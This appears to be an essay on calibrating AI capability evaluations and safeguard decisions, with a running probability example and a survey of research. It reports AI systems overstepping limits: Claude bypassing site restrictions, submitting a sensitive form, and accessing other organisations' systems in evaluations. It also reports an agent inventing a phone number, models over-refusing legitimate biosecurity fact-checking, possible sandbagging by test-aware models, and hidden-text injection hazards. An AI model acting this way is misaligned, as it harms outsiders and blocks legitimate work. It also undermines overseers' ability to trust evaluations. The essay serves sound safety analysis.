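The table changes one part of the example at a time and keeps the cut-off at 4.8%.

| Change | Central estimate | Probability of danger | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 20% | Yes |
| Deployment correction of −2.0 | 13% | 4% | No |
| Both standard deviations 1.5 | 29% | 34% | Yes |
| Both standard deviations halved | 29% | 4.8% | Borderline |
| Errors correlated at +0.5 | 29% | 25% | Yes |
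| Errors correlated at −0.5 | 29% | 12% | Yes |
| Danger line at 30% | 29% | 49% | Yes |

The two errors could easily be correlated. A model that is unexpectedly good at recovering from its own mistakes would gain more from better tools and lose less under real conditions, so both errors would make it more dangerous than expected. A fragile scaffold might add a lot in the test and then break in the field, so the errors would work in opposite directions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes handling such dependence with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain quantities influence one another. However, there is little data for estimating the strength of those influences.

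A bell curve also leaves out the possibility that the whole analysis is wrong. Barnett and Thiergart warn that testers may never think of the route an attacker takes. If there were a 5% chance that testers had missed something serious enough to put the model over the line, the probability of danger in the row with a deployment correction of −2.0 would rise from 4% to about 9%, and the answer would change from no to yes. Testers can't measure that 5%, but leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero.

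### Releases that a developer can and cannot undo

A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers after release, which reduces the harm from a miss. Suppose a miss would cause 20 units of harm if a dangerous model stayed unguarded for two years. If the harm builds up evenly and the developer adds safeguards after three months, the miss causes only 2.5 units. The cut-off rises to 29%, and safeguards are no longer warranted in the example.

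But harm from a catastrophic attack doesn't build up evenly, since a single success in the first month could cause most of it. The developer also has to notice the problem before correcting it. The possibility of later correction is therefore a better reason to tolerate uncertainty about frequent, minor fraud than about biological weapons.

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot later correct a mistake, and attackers can retrain the model. If retraining raises the elicitation correction from 1.5 to 2.5, the probability of danger in the example rises from 20% to 54%. Worst-case training before release, which OpenAI tried with gpt-oss, can reduce uncertainty about that correction. A false alarm may also do more harm, because withholding the weights prevents researchers from studying and adapting the model.

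Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a public service, less for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights. In their illustrative calculation for a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, access restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year.

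The 1.5% figure is based on the researchers' guesses about attackers and on an estimate of global cybercrime losses that ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers acknowledge that the $1 billion limit comes from laws that apply it to a single incident, not a year's total. The calculation is more useful for showing what an auditor would need to measure, such as how often an ineligible customer gets approved for restricted access.

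### Reporting the ceiling and the routine

A developer can reduce the uncertainty by reporting a model's best result separately from its typical result. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded after one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some passwords or keys. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 went on developing the app, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it.

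A single success like this gives early warning but not a success rate. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the best result alongside either pass@k for a large *k* or the success rate per dollar. The success rate per dollar is especially useful for setting a threshold because testers can use it to estimate what an attacker with a given budget could afford.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested routine performance by planting everyday hazards in agents' tasks. One hazard was text hidden in a record to redirect the agent. Another was an action that failed without any indication of whether it had taken effect. All 16 models did worse with the hazards. Lia and Dipta conclude that a score in a clean environment is a ceiling on real-world performance. That is a good argument for a deployment correction, but the ceiling holds only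 for the set-up they tested, since a better scaffold could raise scores both with and without the hazards.

Rabanser and colleagues add that testers should measure whether an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. Two models with the same success rate may be unequally dangerous, because an attacker who can't check the results benefits from an agent whose confidence indicates when it is probably wrong.

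### Testing in stages

Testers can run cheap tests first and move to the most expensive ones only when the result is close enough to the cut-off that new evidence could change the decision. Safeguards can stay on in the meantime, as they did while OpenAI investigated Astra.

A failed attempt to elicit a dangerous ability is useful evidence of safety only if the testers would probably have succeeded with a dangerous model. Kaur proposes measuring this with a *positive control*, a model already known to have the ability. Suppose a red team succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and wrongly reports danger in 10% of safe ones. If this team fails, the odds of danger are divided by nine, so the 20% probability in the example would fall to 2.7%, below the cut-off. If the team succeeded with only 60% of dangerous models, its failure would lower the probability only to 10%.

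These detection rates are illustrative. Kaur notes that developers often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed with them. The control is also less informative if the new model can recognise a test and hide its ability but the reference model can't. Testers must not count the failed attempt twice, once here and once in their elicitation correction.

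Fixed lists of harmful prompts can find common failures but often miss rare ones. If none of 520 independent prompts gets a harmful answer, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass the same test 59% of the time, and would give about 1,000 harmful answers to a million such requests.

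Prompts built from the same template provide less evidence than independent ones. By Kaur's formula, 1,000 prompts in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much evidence as 294 independent prompts.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats the most dangerous ability that tests have detected as a lower bound on the true level. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing a model that has passed the threshold by a distance *d* is e^(−*rd*), where *r* is the sensitivity. With *r* equal to 1, tests miss 37% of models one unit past the threshold and 5% of those three units past it. Tests are therefore likely to detect a crossing late. Bova and colleagues recommend investing both in tests near the current level of ability and in tests of more severe dangers, so that the harder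 tests are ready when models reach that level.

### Forecasting and fixing the rules in advance

An elicitation correction also has to cover improvements attackers will make before the next evaluation. If better tools are likely to add another 0.5 to the log-odds by then, the probability of danger in the example rises from 20% to 36%. Testers can make such forecasts for each model and later compare them with what people achieved, to see whether their standard deviation of 0.7 was realistic.

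Barnett and Thiergart doubt that forecasters will have time to build a good track record, because there may be few generations of models before one is dangerous. That is a strong objection to relying on forecasts of entirely new abilities. Forecasts of how much a new scaffold will improve an existing model are easier to check, since results may come within months.

Developers should also decide before testing which results would trigger safeguards. Kaur recommends preregistering the harms to test for, the rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule. Mowshowitz asked what result would have led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5.2 met its CB-2 threshold, and preregistration would have answered that question. It would also prevent a developer from changing the standard after an inconvenient score.

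A preregistered rule can still let one lucky run decide the result. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. They use the lower end of a confidence interval to guard against a lucky run, but the kind of interval they chose has a lower end above zero after even one success.

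The rule also does little to prevent misses. A model that completes the range 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and testers would then place it below the threshold. With 30 attempts, the chance falls to 4%. To rule out danger, testers should use the upper end of the interval, which is still about 26% after ten failures.

### Calibrating benchmarks with trials

Luca Righetti, writing for METR, proposes running randomised trials with people about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean. A benchmark can test each new model within days, whereas a trial takes many weeks. If several trials compared benchmark scores with people's success in the laboratory, developers could use the results to estimate the deployment correction for models released between trials.

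In the running example, suppose a trial confirmed that the deployment correction was exactly −1.0. The probability of danger would fall from 20% to 10%, which is still above the cut-off because the elicitation correction remains uncertain. If the trial instead found a correction of exactly −2.0, the probability would fall below 1%. A trial is therefore most valuable when it could change the central estimate. Even a perfect trial would not remove the need for good elicitation.

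The Active Site trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the odds of success, so one trial of that size could not set a correction precisely. Running two trials a year would help if researchers kept the tasks similar enough to combine the results.

Righetti thinks the main obstacle to such trials is a shortage of people who can run them well, rather than a lack of money. He notes that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, and that adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. He suggests that companies pool funds or that government institutes run the trials.

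The benchmark must also distinguish between new models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. If almost every model gets full marks, a trial can't show what a higher score would mean, so researchers should calibrate the harder tasks.

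Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse and whose risk it can tolerate until the next trial. He also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good filters take months to develop and early use reveals which harmless requests they block. In the decision rule, this preparation lowers *F*, so developers can justify acting on weaker evidence.

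### The cost of realism

More realistic tests can reduce uncertainty in the deployment correction, but they can also affect people outside the test. The agent in the App Store experiment invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact. It has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

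This was a reasonable response to the risk to outsiders, but it makes the tests less realistic. If the loss of realism increased the standard deviation of the deployment correction from 0.8 to 1.2, the probability of danger in the example would rise from 20% to 26%. Copies of real websites could restore some of the realism, although a model may more easily identify them as part of a test.

Attempts to isolate a test from the internet can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not include those from the fourth incident.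 A later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. So a developer that wants realistic tests also has to pay for secure test networks and for checking what its models did.

### The dispute over precaution

Barnett and Thiergart think developers should have to show that their tests are adequate. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their evaluations, including that the proxy task is valid and the elicitation sufficient, and outside experts would review them. For high-risk systems, development would have to stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports part of their case, saying that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

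If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the decision rule's cut-off is a 0.01% chance that the model is dangerous. With uncertainty as large as in the example, a developer could not get below that cut-off using test results alone, so it would have to restrict every capable model or find other evidence of safety. This strict standard is easiest to defend for a model that might act by itself, because its abilities may exceed anything testers can elicit and the danger may begin before release. For misuse by amateurs, testers can plausibly outperform the attackers, so an estimate with a margin is more reasonable.

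Strict rules also produce false alarms, some of which affect people working to reduce the danger. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) describes using AI agents to check the facts in a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject, and Turner eventually did the checking by hand.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasise such costs and the obstacles attackers face outside the computer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. They argue for building *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, through measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. Their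 earlier essay for the institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, warns that drastic interventions could make the risks from AI worse.

They also argue that restrictions delay attackers only briefly, since widely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Suppose safeguards on one model delay attackers by four months in a two-year period, and so prevent a sixth of the harm. The cut-off then rises from 4.8% to 23%, and the 20% in the example is no longer high enough to justify safeguards. But this calculation counts every month equally, and the early months may matter more if defenders use them, as the advance warning about the PHP flaws suggests.

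Kapoor and Narayanan's point about obstacles is stronger for biology than for hacking. Most novices in the Active Site biology trial failed at the laboratory work. For hacking, they concede that attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt new technology, and GPT-6.2 Astra has since beaten Zero Energy, although that network had no security team.

Greater resilience can help a model meet a safety threshold. If better defences lowered attackers' log-odds of success by another 1.0, the deployment correction in the example would be −2.0 and the probability of danger would fall to 4%, just below the cut-off. Better defences would also protect against attackers using other developers' models. But a developer should count defences only once they exist, so a plan to screen DNA orders in two years' time shouldn't count towards releasing a model today.

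Part of the disagreement is about which precautions are in question. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly oppose government control over what companies may release, which is far more costly than a developer's own filters. The decision rule gives each precaution its own cut-off. If a miss still costs 20 units, monitoring (0.2 units) is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 1%, filters (1 unit) when it exceeds 4.8%, and withholding the model (10 units) only when it exceeds 33%. At 20%, the developer should monitor the model and filter its answers, but still release it. Working filters make withholding even harder to justify, because they already remove some of the harm. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't rely on these lesser precautions, since users can remove the filters and run their own copies without monitoring.
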